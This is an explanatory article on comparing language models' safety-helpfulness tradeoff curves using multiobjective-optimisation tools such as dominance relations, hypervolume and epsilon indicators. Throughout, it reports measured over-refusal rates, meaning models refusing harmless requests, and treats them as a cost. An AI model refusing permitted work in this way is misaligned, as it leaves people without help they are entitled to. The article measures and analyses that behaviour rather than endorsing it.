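# Comparing noisy safety-helpfulness tradeoff curves

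## What a safety-helpfulness front is and when one beats another

A safety-helpfulness front is the set of best measured compromises between a language model's safety, meaning that it does not assist with harmful requests, and its helpfulness, meaning that it assists with harmless ones. The two conflict because the easiest way to make a model safer is to make it refuse more, and a model that refuses more tends to refuse harmless requests too. Developers can usually adjust the balance, for instance by changing the mix of training data, moving a threshold or rewording the model's standing instructions. Each position of such a control is a *setting*, and measuring the model at a setting gives a point with a safety score and a helpfulness score. The front is what remains after removing every point that is no better than some other point on either score and worse on at least one.

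Comparing two methods by one pair of scores each can be misleading. If one method yields the safer model and the other the more helpful one, the difference may only reflect the settings the developers chose. Comparing whole fronts avoids this problem, but two curves, unlike two numbers, often can't be ranked. The terms for comparing fronts come from multiobjective optimisation, the study of problems with several objectives, where researchers needed them to compare search algorithms.

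### Measuring the two axes

An evaluator needs two sets of prompts. Harmful prompts ask for things that a model ought not to provide. Harmless prompts ask for acceptable things, often in words that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The model answers every prompt, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each answer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 openly downloadable models with three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Two rates follow from the labels. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers harmfully. Low is good for both, so subtracting them from 100% gives scores on which higher is better:

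safety = 100% − harmful compliance rate

helpfulness = 100% − over-refusal rate

A model that refuses everything scores 100% for safety and 0% for helpfulness, so neither rate means much alone. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts, Al Hasan and Biswas report 99.70% safety and 88.88% helpfulness for Llama-3-8B, and 70.29% safety and 99.74% helpfulness for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

Other papers define their scores differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measures safety as the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. A harmless reply that corrects the user's premise without refusing therefore counts as a failure, whereas the three-label scheme counts it as safe. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses four automated attacks based on the 400 harmful behaviours in the HarmBench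 benchmark, and measures safety as the average share of attempts that the model withstands. It measures helpfulness as the share of safe prompts in another benchmark, XSTest, that the model does not refuse.

An evaluation can also score a single answer on both axes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method in which a reward model gives each answer to a safety-related prompt one score for safety and another for helpfulness. An answer that withholds the dangerous part and offers a safe alternative can then earn credit for helpfulness, which a count of refusals would miss. The definitions below work with any of these choices, as long as both fronts use the same one. Overlaying two fronts measured with different prompts, attacks or judges is meaningless because their axes measure different things.

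### How a setting traces a curve

Joad and colleagues *steered* the model Gemma-2-9B towards refusing by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They derived several vectors, each from a different kind of request that a model might decline. For each vector, they varied only the steering strength, using four values. The scores below are for two of these vectors and are written as (safety, helpfulness), where safety is a percentage of 100 harmful prompts and helpfulness is a percentage of 100 harmless ones.

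| Steering strength | Vector from requests beyond the model's abilities | Vector from incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (89, 78) | (94, 80) |
| 30 | (91, 62) | (92, 62) |
| 60 | (95, 31) | (94, 53) |
| 100 | (99, 4) | (98, 12) |

In the middle column every increase in strength gains some safety and loses some helpfulness, so all four points belong to the front. In the right-hand column strength 30 is worse than strength 10 on both axes, and strength 60 only matches the safety of strength 10 while losing 27 points of helpfulness. Both settings drop out, which leaves a front of two points. (The percentages describe this test only. The experimenters picked prompts so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly.)

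A more extreme setting is not always safer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* reports a steering experiment on two small Qwen3 models in which refusal of unsafe requests peaked at a steering strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to nearly zero at higher strengths. A setting beyond such a peak stays on the front only if it is more helpful than every other setting that is at least as safe.

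### Three things that papers call a tradeoff curve

The steering curves come from one model, with the same trained weights, run at several settings. Whoever deploys such a model can move along the curve by changing the setting.

A curve can also come from running one *recipe*, meaning a training procedure and its data, several times with different weights on safety and helpfulness. Kim and colleagues trained models on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Each proportion produced one model, and each model one point on the curve. They repeated this for four training methods, which gave them four curves to compare. Raising the proportion of harmful prompts made the models safer and more likely to refuse. Each new point on such a curve requires another training run, and neighbouring points can differ because of random variation in training as well as the change in weight.

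Some papers use the same phrase for a scatter plot of unrelated models. Al Hasan and Biswas plot models from many developers together and mark a "Pareto frontier". In their full results for OR-Bench, only two models are on the frontier, Qwen-2.5-32B at (100.00, 99.83) and Mistral-7B at (86.21, 99.96), and no adjustable setting turns one into the other. Such a plot can help a buyer choose among finished products, but it gives little information about what any training method can achieve. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, likewise report that their model SEAR-1.5B has the best "safety-refusal trade-off" among open models of its class and size, which is a claim about where one point sits relative to others.

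The distinction affects whether a tradeoff appears at all. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents (2026)* reports that agents from different training configurations fell along one descending line (R² = 0.77), with gains in safety matched by proportional losses in helpfulness. Training for both aims at once only produced another point on that line. Across the 21 models studied by Al Hasan and Biswas, over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation (−0.03), but differences between developers can hide a tradeoff that each of them faces.

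### Dominance between points and between fronts

One point *weakly dominates* another if it is at least as good on both axes. It *dominates* the other if it is also better on at least one, and *strictly dominates* it if it is better on both. Two points are *incomparable* if neither weakly dominates the other.

In 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions it uses on its own website. On requests about disordered eating, the system prompt raised the rate of harmless answers from 95.69% to 99.43%, while refusals of benign questions stayed at zero. The point (99.43, 100) therefore dominates (95.69, 100), though not strictly. On suicide and self-harm, adding the system prompt moved the model from (99.30, 100) to (100, 99.55), so the two points are incomparable.

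*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2002) gives the standard definitions for comparing whole fronts. It calls a front an "approximation set" because an algorithm's output approximates the best compromises that exist. It treats low values as good, so readers have to reverse its inequalities. The table applies the definitions to a front G and the fixed front F = {(80, 70), (70, 80)}. Each example shows the strongest relation that holds.

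| Relation of G to F | Condition | Example of G |
|---|---|---|
| strictly dominates | for every point of F, some point of G is better on both axes | {(85, 75), (75, 85)} |
| dominates | for every point of F, some point of G dominates it | {(80, 75), (70, 85)} |
| better | G weakly dominates F, and the two are not the same | {(80, 70), (75, 75), (70, 80)} |
| weakly dominates | for every point of F, some point of G is at least as good on both axes | {(80, 70), (70, 80)} |
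| incomparable | neither front weakly dominates the other | {(85, 75)} |

Each of the first four relations implies the next. The example for "better" qualifies because it contains all of F plus one more point. Only a front identical to F weakly dominates F without being better than F. The single point (85, 75) is safer than either point of F, but it cannot replace (70, 80) for someone who needs 80% helpfulness.

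Most claims of superiority require the "better" relation. Zitzler and colleagues argue that "outperforms" should at least imply that one algorithm's outcome is better than the other's in this sense. The relation doesn't measure the size of an advantage, and a tenth of a percentage point at one setting is enough. This is one reason researchers also compute summary numbers such as hypervolume, the area that a front dominates.

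### Goals and attained regions

We can also describe these relations using goals, and this is the description that carries over to noisy data. A *goal* is a pair of minimum levels, such as 75% safety and 70% helpfulness. A front *attains* a goal if at least one of its points meets both levels. Meeting each level at a different setting does not count. This follows the definition in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function* (Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall, 2001).

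Take two invented fronts, again in percent:

A = {(90, 60), (80, 75), (70, 85)}

B = {(88, 58), (78, 74), (60, 90)}

A and B both attain the goal (75, 70), A with its point (80, 75) and B with its point (78, 74). Only A attains (70, 80), and only B attains (55, 88).

A front's attained region is the set of all goals it attains. *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget (2017)*, which also treats high values as good, calls essentially the same thing the "attained set". On a graph with safety on the horizontal axis and helpfulness on the vertical, each point attains the rectangle below and to the left of it, and the region is the union of these rectangles. Its outer edge is a staircase. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, describe this edge as the tightest goals known to be attainable, and they warn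 against drawing a smooth line through the points. The true curve may not be smooth, and no known solution produces the values in between. A straight line from (90, 60) to (80, 75) would credit A with (85, 67.5), which no measured setting delivers. A deployer could come close to that value on average by sending each prompt at random to one of the two settings, but that mixture is a new setting, which an evaluator should measure and add to the front.

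For any two fronts A and B, A weakly dominates B exactly when A attains every goal that B attains, which means that A's attained region contains B's.

1. Suppose that A weakly dominates B, and that B attains some goal. Then a point b of B meets both levels of the goal. Some point of A is at least as good as b on both axes, so it meets them too, and A attains the goal.
2. Suppose instead that A attains every goal that B attains. Any point b of B is itself a goal, and B attains it. So A attains it as well, which means that some point of A is at least as good as b on both axes. This is true of every point of B, so A weakly dominates B.

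Front A is better than front B when A's region contains all of B's region and more. If the regions are equal, the fronts are too, because no point on a front dominates another point on it.

In the example, A's (90, 60) strictly dominates B's (88, 58), and A's (80, 75) strictly dominates B's (78, 74). No point in A reaches 90% helpfulness, so A does not cover B's third point. B covers none of A's points, so the fronts are incomparable. The goals that only B attains are those with a helpfulness target above 85% and up to 90% and a safety target of at most 60%. If a developer had decided beforehand that safety below 70% was unacceptable, B's third point would not count, and A would strictly dominate the rest of B.

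A single extreme setting can thus keep one front from beating another. A model that complies with every request has 100% helpfulness, and only a front that also reaches 100% helpfulness can cover that point. Anyone can add that point to a poor front to keep it from being beaten. The range of settings therefore needs as much care as the choice of prompts, and fixing it before anyone has seen the curves removes the temptation to widen it.

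The comparisons so far have treated every score as exact, but small errors can change the result. The two steering fronts of Joad and colleagues are also incomparable. The front from incomplete requests, {(94, 80), (98, 12)}, covers (89, 78) and (91, 62) but misses (95, 31) and (99, 4) by one percentage point of safety each, which is one answer on 100 harmful prompts. One more refusal at strength 10 and one more at strength 100 would have made this front better than the other. A different sample of prompts or a different judge could have produced those two refusals. Because every point is an estimate, comparing fronts also requires a standard for how much evidence is enough to say that one really beats another.

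## Why no set of scores for single fronts can detect dominance

Researchers often reduce each noisy front to a single number, which they can average over runs, test for significance and print in a table. *Performance indicators in multiobjective optimization* (2021) reviews 63 such scores in four groups, which measure how many points a front has, how close it comes to the best possible front, how its points are distributed and how wide a range they cover. However, this reduction loses information even when every measurement is exact. Zitzler and colleagues proved in 2002 that no finite list of such scores can determine, for every pair of fronts, whether one is better than the other.

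### Scores and the rules that use them

A *unary indicator* is a function that assigns a real number to each front, calculated from that front alone. The highest safety score on a front is a unary indicator, and so is its number of points. To compare fronts A and B with k indicators, an evaluator calculates k numbers for each front and applies a fixed rule E to them, which returns true or false. Zitzler and colleagues call the indicators and the rule together a *comparison method*:

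C(A, B) = E(I(A), I(B)), where I(A) = (I₁(A), …, Iₖ(A))

The rule can be as complicated as anyone likes, but the numbers are its only input.

A comparison method is *compatible* with the relation "better" if it returns true only when A is better than B. It is *complete* if it returns true whenever A is better than B. Either property is easy to get alone. Zitzler and colleagues point out in the 2003 journal version of their work that a method that always returns false is compatible with every relation, and one that always returns true is complete. A method needs both properties to detect whether A is better than B.

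Take the two invented fronts from before:

A = {(90, 60), (80, 75), (70, 85)}

B = {(88, 58), (78, 74), (60, 90)}

One compatible method takes the lowest and highest numbers on each front, across both axes, and returns true if A's lowest is above B's highest. Every point of A then beats every point of B on both axes, so A strictly dominates B. The method is far from complete, though. For example, A strictly dominates the shorter front {(88, 58), (78, 74)}, but the method returns false because A's lowest number, 60, is below the shorter front's highest, 88.

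### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of Zitzler and colleagues applies to problems with two or more objectives that can take any real value. For these problems, no comparison method based on a finite number of unary indicators is both compatible and complete with respect to "better". The same is true for weak dominance, dominance, strict dominance and incomparability. The proof only uses a small square of possible objective values, so the objectives need not range over all real numbers.

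The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some method with k indicators returns true exactly when its first front is better than its second.

1. Draw a straight line from (60, 90) to (90, 60) and leave out its ends. Each point on it has the form (x, 150 − x), so moving along the line loses exactly as much helpfulness as it gains in safety. Any two different points on the line are therefore incomparable.
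2. Since no point on the line dominates another, every non-empty set of points from the line is a front. Some of these fronts have two points, and others have infinitely many. Apart from the empty set, there are as many fronts as there are subsets of the line.
3. Any two different fronts F and G on the line must have different scores. One of them contains a point that the other lacks, so let z be a point of F that is not in G.
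   - If F has other points too, F is better than {z}. G is not better than {z}, because the only point on the line that weakly dominates z is z itself. The method must return true for F against {z} and false for G against {z}. If F and G had the same scores, the rule would have the same input in both cases and could not give two different results.
   - If F is only {z} and G has several points, the same argument works with the roles exchanged, using any point of G.
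   - If F is {z} and G is {w}, add a third point v from the line. The front {z, v} is better than {z} but not better than {w}, so {z} and {w} must have different scores.
4. The scores of one front are a list of k real numbers. There are exactly as many such lists as there are points on the line. But by a theorem of Georg Cantor, every set has more subsets than elements, even when the set is infinite. There are therefore more fronts on the line than lists of scores, so two different fronts must share a list, which contradicts step 3.

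The proof holds whatever the indicators measure. A score for closeness to the ideal and another for variety cannot together detect dominance, and neither can a thousand scores. The theorem does not rule out binary indicators, which are numbers calculated from two fronts at once.

The impossibility result also does not rule out using infinitely many unary indicators. We can give each goal its own indicator, which is 1 if the front attains the goal and 0 otherwise. Front A is better than front B exactly when A has a 1 for every goal where B has a 1, and also for at least one goal where B has a 0. This is the earlier comparison of attained regions written in numbers, and it is the idea behind the attainment function.

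### Codes that escape the theorem

The proof relies on fronts with infinitely many points, but no experiment tests infinitely many settings. If no front has more than some fixed number of points, a single indicator is enough to detect dominance, because its digits can encode the whole front (Zitzler and colleagues, Corollary 1).

Suppose fronts have at most two points and all scores are two-digit percentages. We can encode a front as one number by listing its points from the safest to the most helpful, then writing the first digits of all the coordinates followed by their second digits. The front {(80, 75), (70, 85)} has the coordinates 80, 75, 70 and 85, so it becomes 0.87780505. A front with only one point repeats it, so {(80, 75)} becomes 0.87870505. The rule decodes both numbers to recover the two fronts, then compares them point by point.

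This satisfies the definitions, but the number is useless as a measure of quality. In the example, the two-point front is better and has the lower number. Zitzler and colleagues call the result theoretical because the number does not measure how much better one front is than another.

The contradiction in step 4 also disappears without a fixed limit on the number of points, as long as every front is finite. Lizárraga, Hernández Aguirre and Botello Rionda (2008) showed in *On the Possibility to Create a Compatible–Complete Unary Comparison Method* that there are only as many finite fronts as there are real numbers. In earlier versions of the report, they called Theorem 1 flawed. They withdrew that criticism in the revised version and explained that both results are correct because the two results start from different premises.

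Lizárraga and colleagues left open whether a compatible and complete method exists for finite fronts. Another code shows that one does. The goals whose two levels are both ratios of whole numbers can be numbered in a list. Each front then gets a decimal number whose nth digit after the decimal point is 1 if the front attains the nth goal and 0 if it does not. If A does not weakly dominate B, some point b of B lies outside A's attained region. Since A has finitely many points, there is also a numbered goal just below b that A does not attain, and B attains that goal. A therefore weakly dominates B exactly when none of A's digits is lower than the corresponding digit of B.

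Unlike the first code, this number always rises when a front gets better. But it still isn't an ordinary score, because one number is larger even when A and B are incomparable. To see that neither front dominates the other, you have to compare the separate digits.

### Scores where higher means better

People who publish a score expect readers to compare it by size, so Zitzler and colleagues consider a stricter requirement, that A should score at least as high as B on every indicator whenever A weakly dominates B. They say many studies assume this without stating it. To detect weak dominance, the indicators must also satisfy the converse, so that A weakly dominates B exactly when A scores at least as high as B on every indicator.

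Their Theorem 2 shows that this rule needs at least as many indicators as there are objectives, even if each front is a single point. If one indicator were enough for two objectives, it would give (80, 60) a score at least as high as that of (60, 80), or the reverse. By the rule, one point would then weakly dominate the other, but the points are incomparable. For more objectives, the proof shows that with too few indicators, the space of scores would have to contain uncountably many separate boxes, but it can contain only countably many.

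When fronts are compared on safety and helpfulness, a single number per front can therefore never be enough to detect dominance. If each front has only one point, its safety and helpfulness scores are enough, but fronts with several points need more than two numbers.

### Does it matter that measured rates are finite?

A safety rate measured on 100 harmful prompts can take only 101 values. If helpfulness is also a rate on 100 prompts, there are about 3.6 × 10⁵⁹ possible fronts. Because this number is finite, an evaluator could in principle give each front its own whole number and use a lookup table to tell whether one front in a pair dominates the other. The cardinality argument in Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to measured rates.

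This objection is right, but it only reintroduces codes. Under the simple rule above, the evaluator needs one indicator for each possible value on whichever axis has fewer values. That is 101 indicators with 100 prompts of each kind, and 51 with 50 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones.

This many indicators are enough. Suppose that safety is the coarser axis. For each safety level, let one indicator be the highest helpfulness that the front reaches at that level or above, or −1 if it has no such point. The indicators list the height of the front's staircase at each safety level. Front A weakly dominates front B exactly when every indicator is at least as high for A as for B.

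To see why fewer will not do, let p be the number of levels on the coarser axis.

1. Choose p points d₁, …, dₚ on a descending diagonal, so that each is safer and less helpful than the one before. They are all incomparable. Let Dᵢ be the front made of all these points except dᵢ.
2. Dᵢ does not weakly dominate {dᵢ}. By the rule, at least one indicator must be lower for Dᵢ than for {dᵢ}.
3. Suppose that one indicator J did this for two different points, dᵢ and dⱼ. The front Dⱼ contains dᵢ, so it weakly dominates {dᵢ} and J(Dⱼ) ≥ J({dᵢ}). In the same way, J(Dᵢ) ≥ J({dⱼ}). Putting these together gives J(Dᵢ) < J({dᵢ}) ≤ J(Dⱼ) < J({dⱼ}) ≤ J(Dᵢ), so J(Dᵢ) would be smaller than itself.
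4. Each of the p points therefore needs an indicator of its own.

This is a special case of a theorem about ordered sets. The *order dimension* of an ordered set is the smallest number of scales that reproduce its order under the simple rule. The attained regions of fronts form a distributive lattice, because the union and intersection of any two attained regions are also attained regions. Dilworth (1950), in *A Decomposition Theorem for Partially Ordered Sets*, showed that the order dimension of a finite distributive lattice is the largest number of elements that lie directly above any one element. The elements directly above a front are its smallest possible improvements, each of which adds a single goal to the attained region. On a grid of 101 by 101 levels, a front that runs diagonally from corner to corner can have 101 such improvements. Trotter (1975), in *A Note on Dilworth's Embedding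 Theorem*, gives a short proof of an equivalent statement, in which the dimension is the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable elements in the underlying order. Here that order is the grid of goals, and its descending diagonal is such a set.

Testing only a few settings lowers this number but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose every front has at most m points and each axis has more than m levels. The same argument works with m + 1 points on the diagonal, because each Dᵢ then has m points, so at least m + 1 indicators are needed. For m = 1 this gives two, as in Theorem 2. The steering experiment on Gemma-2-9B used four strengths, so a set of scores able to rank any two such fronts would need at least five numbers.

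### What hypervolume can and cannot show

Hypervolume is the best-known unary indicator, and it has a property that most others lack. To calculate it, choose a *reference point* that is worse than every point on the fronts. The hypervolume is the area of the part of the attained region that lies above the reference point on both axes. For a reference point (s, h) and a front with points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), listed from the safest to the most helpful:

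H = (x₁ − s)(y₁ − h) + (x₂ − s)(y₂ − y₁) + … + (xₙ − s)(yₙ − yₙ₋₁)

From the reference point (50, 50), the two example fronts have these values:

H(A) = 40 × 10 + 30 × 15 + 20 × 10 = 1,050

H(B) = 38 × 8 + 28 × 16 + 10 × 16 = 912

If A is better than B, then A has a higher hypervolume, because A's attained region contains all of B's and A also has a point that B does not cover. A small rectangle just below that point lies in A's region but not in B's, so A's region has a larger area. In the terms used above, the rule "H(A) is higher than H(B)" is complete with respect to "better". Many later papers call this property *Pareto compliance*.

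The rule is not compatible, because H(A) > H(B) implies only that B is not better than A. A might be better than B, or the two might be incomparable. Zitzler and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that a complete method based on unary indicators can do no better than this. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) also warns that the hypervolumes of A and B don't determine whether A is better.

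For incomparable fronts, the order can depend on the reference point:

| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 1,050 | 912 | A |
| (50, 0) | 3,050 | 2,812 | A |
| (0, 50) | 2,800 | 2,912 | B |
| (0, 0) | 7,300 | 7,312 | B |

The differences come from the goals that only one front attains. Those that only B attains form a strip 5 points high, from the reference point's safety level up to 60%. The strip's area is 50 with the reference point at (50, 50) and 300 with it at (0, 0). The area that only A attains grows much less, from 188 to 288. Moving the reference point to zero safety gives more weight to B's most helpful setting because this counts goals with safety targets so low that few developers would set them.

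As the reference point moves along the diagonal, the order of the hypervolumes changes at (4, 4). A has the higher hypervolume from every reference point between (5, 5) and (55, 55), yet A is not better than B. Getting the same order from many reference points therefore does not prove dominance. But if either front were better than the other, it would have the higher hypervolume from every reference point below both fronts, so two valid reference points that give opposite orders prove that the fronts are incomparable.

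The position of the reference point also affects whether hypervolume rises at all. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) calls the choice crucial and requires every point of the true best front to dominate the reference point. That requirement is slightly too weak for the guarantee above. The reference point has to be strictly below every setting that should count on both axes, because a setting level with it on one axis adds no area. Suppose a developer will accept nothing below 70% safety and uses (70, 50) as the reference point. A's hypervolume is then 350. Removing (70, 85), A's most helpful setting, makes the front worse but leaves the hypervolume at 350, even though that setting exactly meets the developer's standard. Similarly, with a reference point of (0, 0), a setting that refuses every prompt adds no area because it scores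 (100, 0).

Other scores with the same property have been slow to appear. According to *R2 v2* (2024), researchers had by then established Pareto compliance only for hypervolume and indicators based on it. That paper proposes a compliant version of R2, a score that averages a front's best value over many weightings of the objectives. Emmerich (2026), in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets*, proves compliance for *magnitude*, which adds the reach of the front along each axis to its hypervolume. With two objectives it is

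magnitude = 1 + (X + Y)/2 + H/4

where X and Y are the distances from the reference point to the front's highest safety and highest helpfulness. Points level with the reference point now count. From (70, 50), removing (70, 85) from A lowers its magnitude from 116 to 111.

Magnitude depends on the units because it adds lengths to an area. Measured from (50, 50), A has a magnitude of 301 and B has 268 if the axes are in percentage points. If the axes use fractions between 0 and 1, the order reverses, with A at 1.401 and B at 1.413. Hypervolume keeps the same order, since changing from percentages to fractions divides every area by 10,000. Magnitude and hypervolume are both compliant, but each still puts one of two incomparable fronts ahead of the other, and averaging over several runs doesn't change that.

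### Scores that show nothing about dominance

Most other common scores do not even support the conclusion that the other front is not better. Zitzler and colleagues list many of them, including these three:

- *Spread* measures how far apart the extreme points of a front are. The single point (95, 95) has zero spread, and it strictly dominates both points of the much wider front {(90, 60), (60, 90)}.
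- *Spacing* measures how much the distances between neighbouring points vary, with lower values meaning a more even front. The points (90, 60), (80, 70) and (70, 80) are perfectly even. Adding (69, 85) makes the front better and the spacing worse.
- *Generational distance* is the average distance from the points of a front to the nearest point of the best possible front, with lower values counting as better.

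Generational distance can rank a front above one that dominates it, even though it looks the most trustworthy because it seems to measure quality directly. Zitzler and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here so that higher scores are better. Let the best possible front be {(99, 100), (100, 90)}, and compare three fronts with one point each. The point (98, 95) strictly dominates (97, 91), which strictly dominates (90, 90). Their generational distances are 5.1, 3.2 and 10.0. The middle point has the lowest, and therefore best, distance only because it is close to (100, 90).

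*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends a corrected version, GD⁺, which it classes as Pareto compliant. GD⁺ ignores any axis on which a point is already as good as the ideal point it is compared with. In the example, GD⁺ gives 2, 3 and 10, the right order. But GD⁺ is still an average over the points of a front. Adding (99, 80) to the front {(98, 95)} improves the front but worsens GD⁺ from 2 to about 6. So GD⁺ is not compliant in the sense used here, where a front improves whenever it gains a point that no other point covers.

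Both distances also require the best possible front, which nobody knows for a language model. The same review suggests substituting a front made from the best points of all the fronts being compared. A method's score then depends on which other methods the study includes.

Reporting several of these scores together does not solve the problem. For example, the front {(97, 91), (98, 90)} beats {(98, 95)} on all three scores. It has more points, a wider spread and, with the same ideal front as before, a lower generational distance (2.6 instead of 5.1). Yet (98, 95) dominates both points in that front, so no developer would have a reason to prefer either of them.

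## Scores that compare two fronts directly

Binary indicators take an ordered pair of fronts and return a number. Theorem 1 does not apply to them because the evaluator still has every point of both fronts when calculating that number.

The simplest score that Zitzler and colleagues give as an example equals 4 if A strictly dominates B, 3 if A dominates B but not strictly, 2 if A is better than B but doesn't dominate it, 1 if the fronts are the same and 0 otherwise. The values for (A, B) and (B, A) together identify every relation defined earlier, but they don't measure how large an advantage is.

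The drawback of these scores is the number of comparisons they require. Comparing front A with front B usually gives a different value from comparing B with A, so t fronts need t(t − 1) values instead of the t needed to score each front separately. Five fronts need 20 values. Two recipes with ten runs each produce 20 fronts and 380 values, of which 200 compare one recipe with the other.

### Epsilon, coverage and binary hypervolume

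The *additive epsilon indicator* ε(A, B) is the smallest number that must be added to both scores of every point in A for A to weakly dominate B. It is negative if A could lose something on both axes and still cover B. When higher scores are better, the formula is

ε(A, B) = max over b in B of ( min over a in A of max(b₁ − a₁, b₂ − a₂) )

The innermost maximum is the larger of a's two shortfalls against b. The minimum picks the point of A that comes closest to covering b, and the outer maximum picks the point of B that A is furthest from covering.

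Take the two example fronts again:

A = {(90, 60), (80, 75), (70, 85)}

B = {(88, 58), (78, 74), (60, 90)}

A's shortfalls against B's three points are −2, −1 and 5, so ε(A, B) = 5. The 5 comes from B's point (60, 90), because A's closest point, (70, 85), is 5 points less helpful. In the other direction, the shortfalls are 2, 2 and 10, so ε(B, A) = 10.

*Coverage*, C(A, B), is the share of B's points that A weakly dominates. A covers two of B's three points and B covers none of A's.

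*Quality Assessment of Pareto Set Approximations* (Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele, 2008) defines *binary hypervolume*, V(A, B), as the area that A dominates and B does not. Like ordinary hypervolume, it needs a reference point. With that point at (50, 50), V(A, B) is 188 and V(B, A) is 50. Of A's 188 units, 110 lie at safety levels between 60% and 70%, where A offers 85% helpfulness and B only 74%.

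| Score | A is better than B exactly when | Value for (A, B) | Value for (B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive epsilon | ε(A, B) ≤ 0 and ε(B, A) > 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Coverage | C(A, B) = 1 and C(B, A) < 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Binary hypervolume | V(A, B) > 0 and V(B, A) = 0 | 188 | 50 |

All three scores show that A and B are incomparable, because in both directions epsilon is above 0, coverage is below 1 and area is above 0. For coverage, Zitzler and colleagues also require both values to be above 0. This is too strict, since B covers none of A's points in the example and the fronts are still incomparable.

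The scores differ in which stronger relations they can detect. A strictly dominates B exactly when ε(A, B) is below 0, and A dominates B exactly when C(A, B) = 1 and C(B, A) = 0. Binary hypervolume can detect neither relation. For example, with (50, 50) as the reference point, (62.5, 66) and (70, 60) each dominate 100 units of area that (60, 60) does not, but only (62.5, 66) beats (60, 60) on both axes.

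### What the sizes mean when fronts cross

In the journal version of their work, Zitzler and colleagues recommend epsilon for general statements because it has a clear interpretation and takes little computation. Its main weakness is that it uses very little of the data. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, point out that the value comes from one point in each front and one axis. In the example, B could be much worse at its other two settings without changing ε(A, B).

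Li and Yao propose a different binary score, the *dominance move*, which is the smallest total distance that the points of one front must move to cover the other front, adding the distances along both axes. A's points must move 5 in total, the same as A's epsilon. B's points must move 17 in total: 4 to bring (88, 58) up to (90, 60), 3 to bring (78, 74) up to (80, 75), and 10 to make (60, 90) as safe as (70, 85), which is the only one of the three moves that epsilon counts.

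A simpler remedy is to report the shortfall at every point instead of only the largest, but this requires care with the direction of the comparison. *MOON-RL* (2026), which presents an optimisation method based on reinforcement learning, plots a value for each of the method's own points. The value is the largest margin by which that point beats some baseline point on both axes. With B as the baseline, A's points get 2, 1 and −5. *MOON-RL* interprets a negative value as meaning that the nearest baseline point dominates the method's point, but (70, 85) gets −5 and no point of B dominates it. Positive values for every point would not prove that A is better, either. Without (70, 85), A would have only the values 2 and 1, and (60, 90) would still be uncovered.

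Coverage has a different problem. It depends on how the evaluator spaces the settings. If B had nine more settings close to (78, 74), all covered by A, then C(A, B) would rise from 2/3 to 11/12, though the range of goals that B attains would hardly change. Zitzler and colleagues also note that coverage does not measure how much better one front is. C(A, B) is 1 whether A leads by a tenth of a point or by 20 points.

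With three or more fronts, pairwise scores may not even produce a ranking:

P = {(92, 52), (70, 70), (51, 91)}

Q = {(91, 51), (72, 72), (50, 90)}

R = {(90, 50), (71, 71), (52, 92)}

P covers two of Q's points and Q covers one of P's, so coverage ranks P ahead of Q. It also ranks Q ahead of R and R ahead of P, which forms a cycle. Epsilon produces the same cycle in reverse. P must be shifted by 2 points to cover Q, while Q must be shifted by only 1 to cover P, so epsilon ranks Q ahead of P. It also ranks R ahead of Q and P ahead of R.

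Even when every score favours the same front, a user may reasonably prefer the other. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* gives an example from software testing, where the objectives are low cost and high code coverage. Eight common indicators, including epsilon, coverage and hypervolume, favour one of two incomparable fronts. But a tester who needs full code coverage would choose the other front, which achieves it at a cost of 450 instead of 500.

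### Symmetric scores and hypervolume differences

An evaluator could halve the number of values by using a *symmetric* indicator, one that satisfies I(B, A) = c − I(A, B) for some constant c, so that the value in one direction determines the value in the other. Theorem 3 of Zitzler and colleagues establishes a limitation of symmetric indicators. Subtracting c/2 from every value makes the constant zero, so that I(B, A) = −I(A, B). Suppose that I(A, B) is larger than I(B, A) exactly when A is better than B.

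1. If A and B are incomparable or identical, neither is better than the other.
2. Neither value can then be larger, so I(A, B) = I(B, A).
3. Each value is also the negative of the other, so both are 0.

A symmetric indicator that detects "better" in this way must therefore give 0 to every pair of crossing fronts, because any other value would make the rule wrongly label one front better. The indicator therefore cannot distinguish crossing fronts from identical ones or measure how they cross.

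The *contribution indicator*, which the same software engineering review describes, has this problem. It combines the points of both fronts, removes any that another point dominates, and scores each front by its share of the points that remain, with shared points counting half for each. The two scores add up to 1. In the example, (90, 60), (80, 75), (70, 85) and (60, 90) remain, so A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4 even though neither front is better.

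The difference between two hypervolumes is symmetric too. With the reference point (50, 50), H(A) − H(B) = 1,050 − 912 = 138, which equals V(A, B) − V(B, A) = 188 − 50. This difference doesn't show the 50 units that only B dominates. If we replace B with {(90, 60), (80, 75), (70, 78.1)}, which also has a hypervolume of 912, the difference is still 138, but now A is better. Binary hypervolume distinguishes the two cases, with values of 188 and 50 in the first and 138 and 0 in the second. The difference depends only on two unary scores, so Theorem 1 rules it out as a test for dominance.

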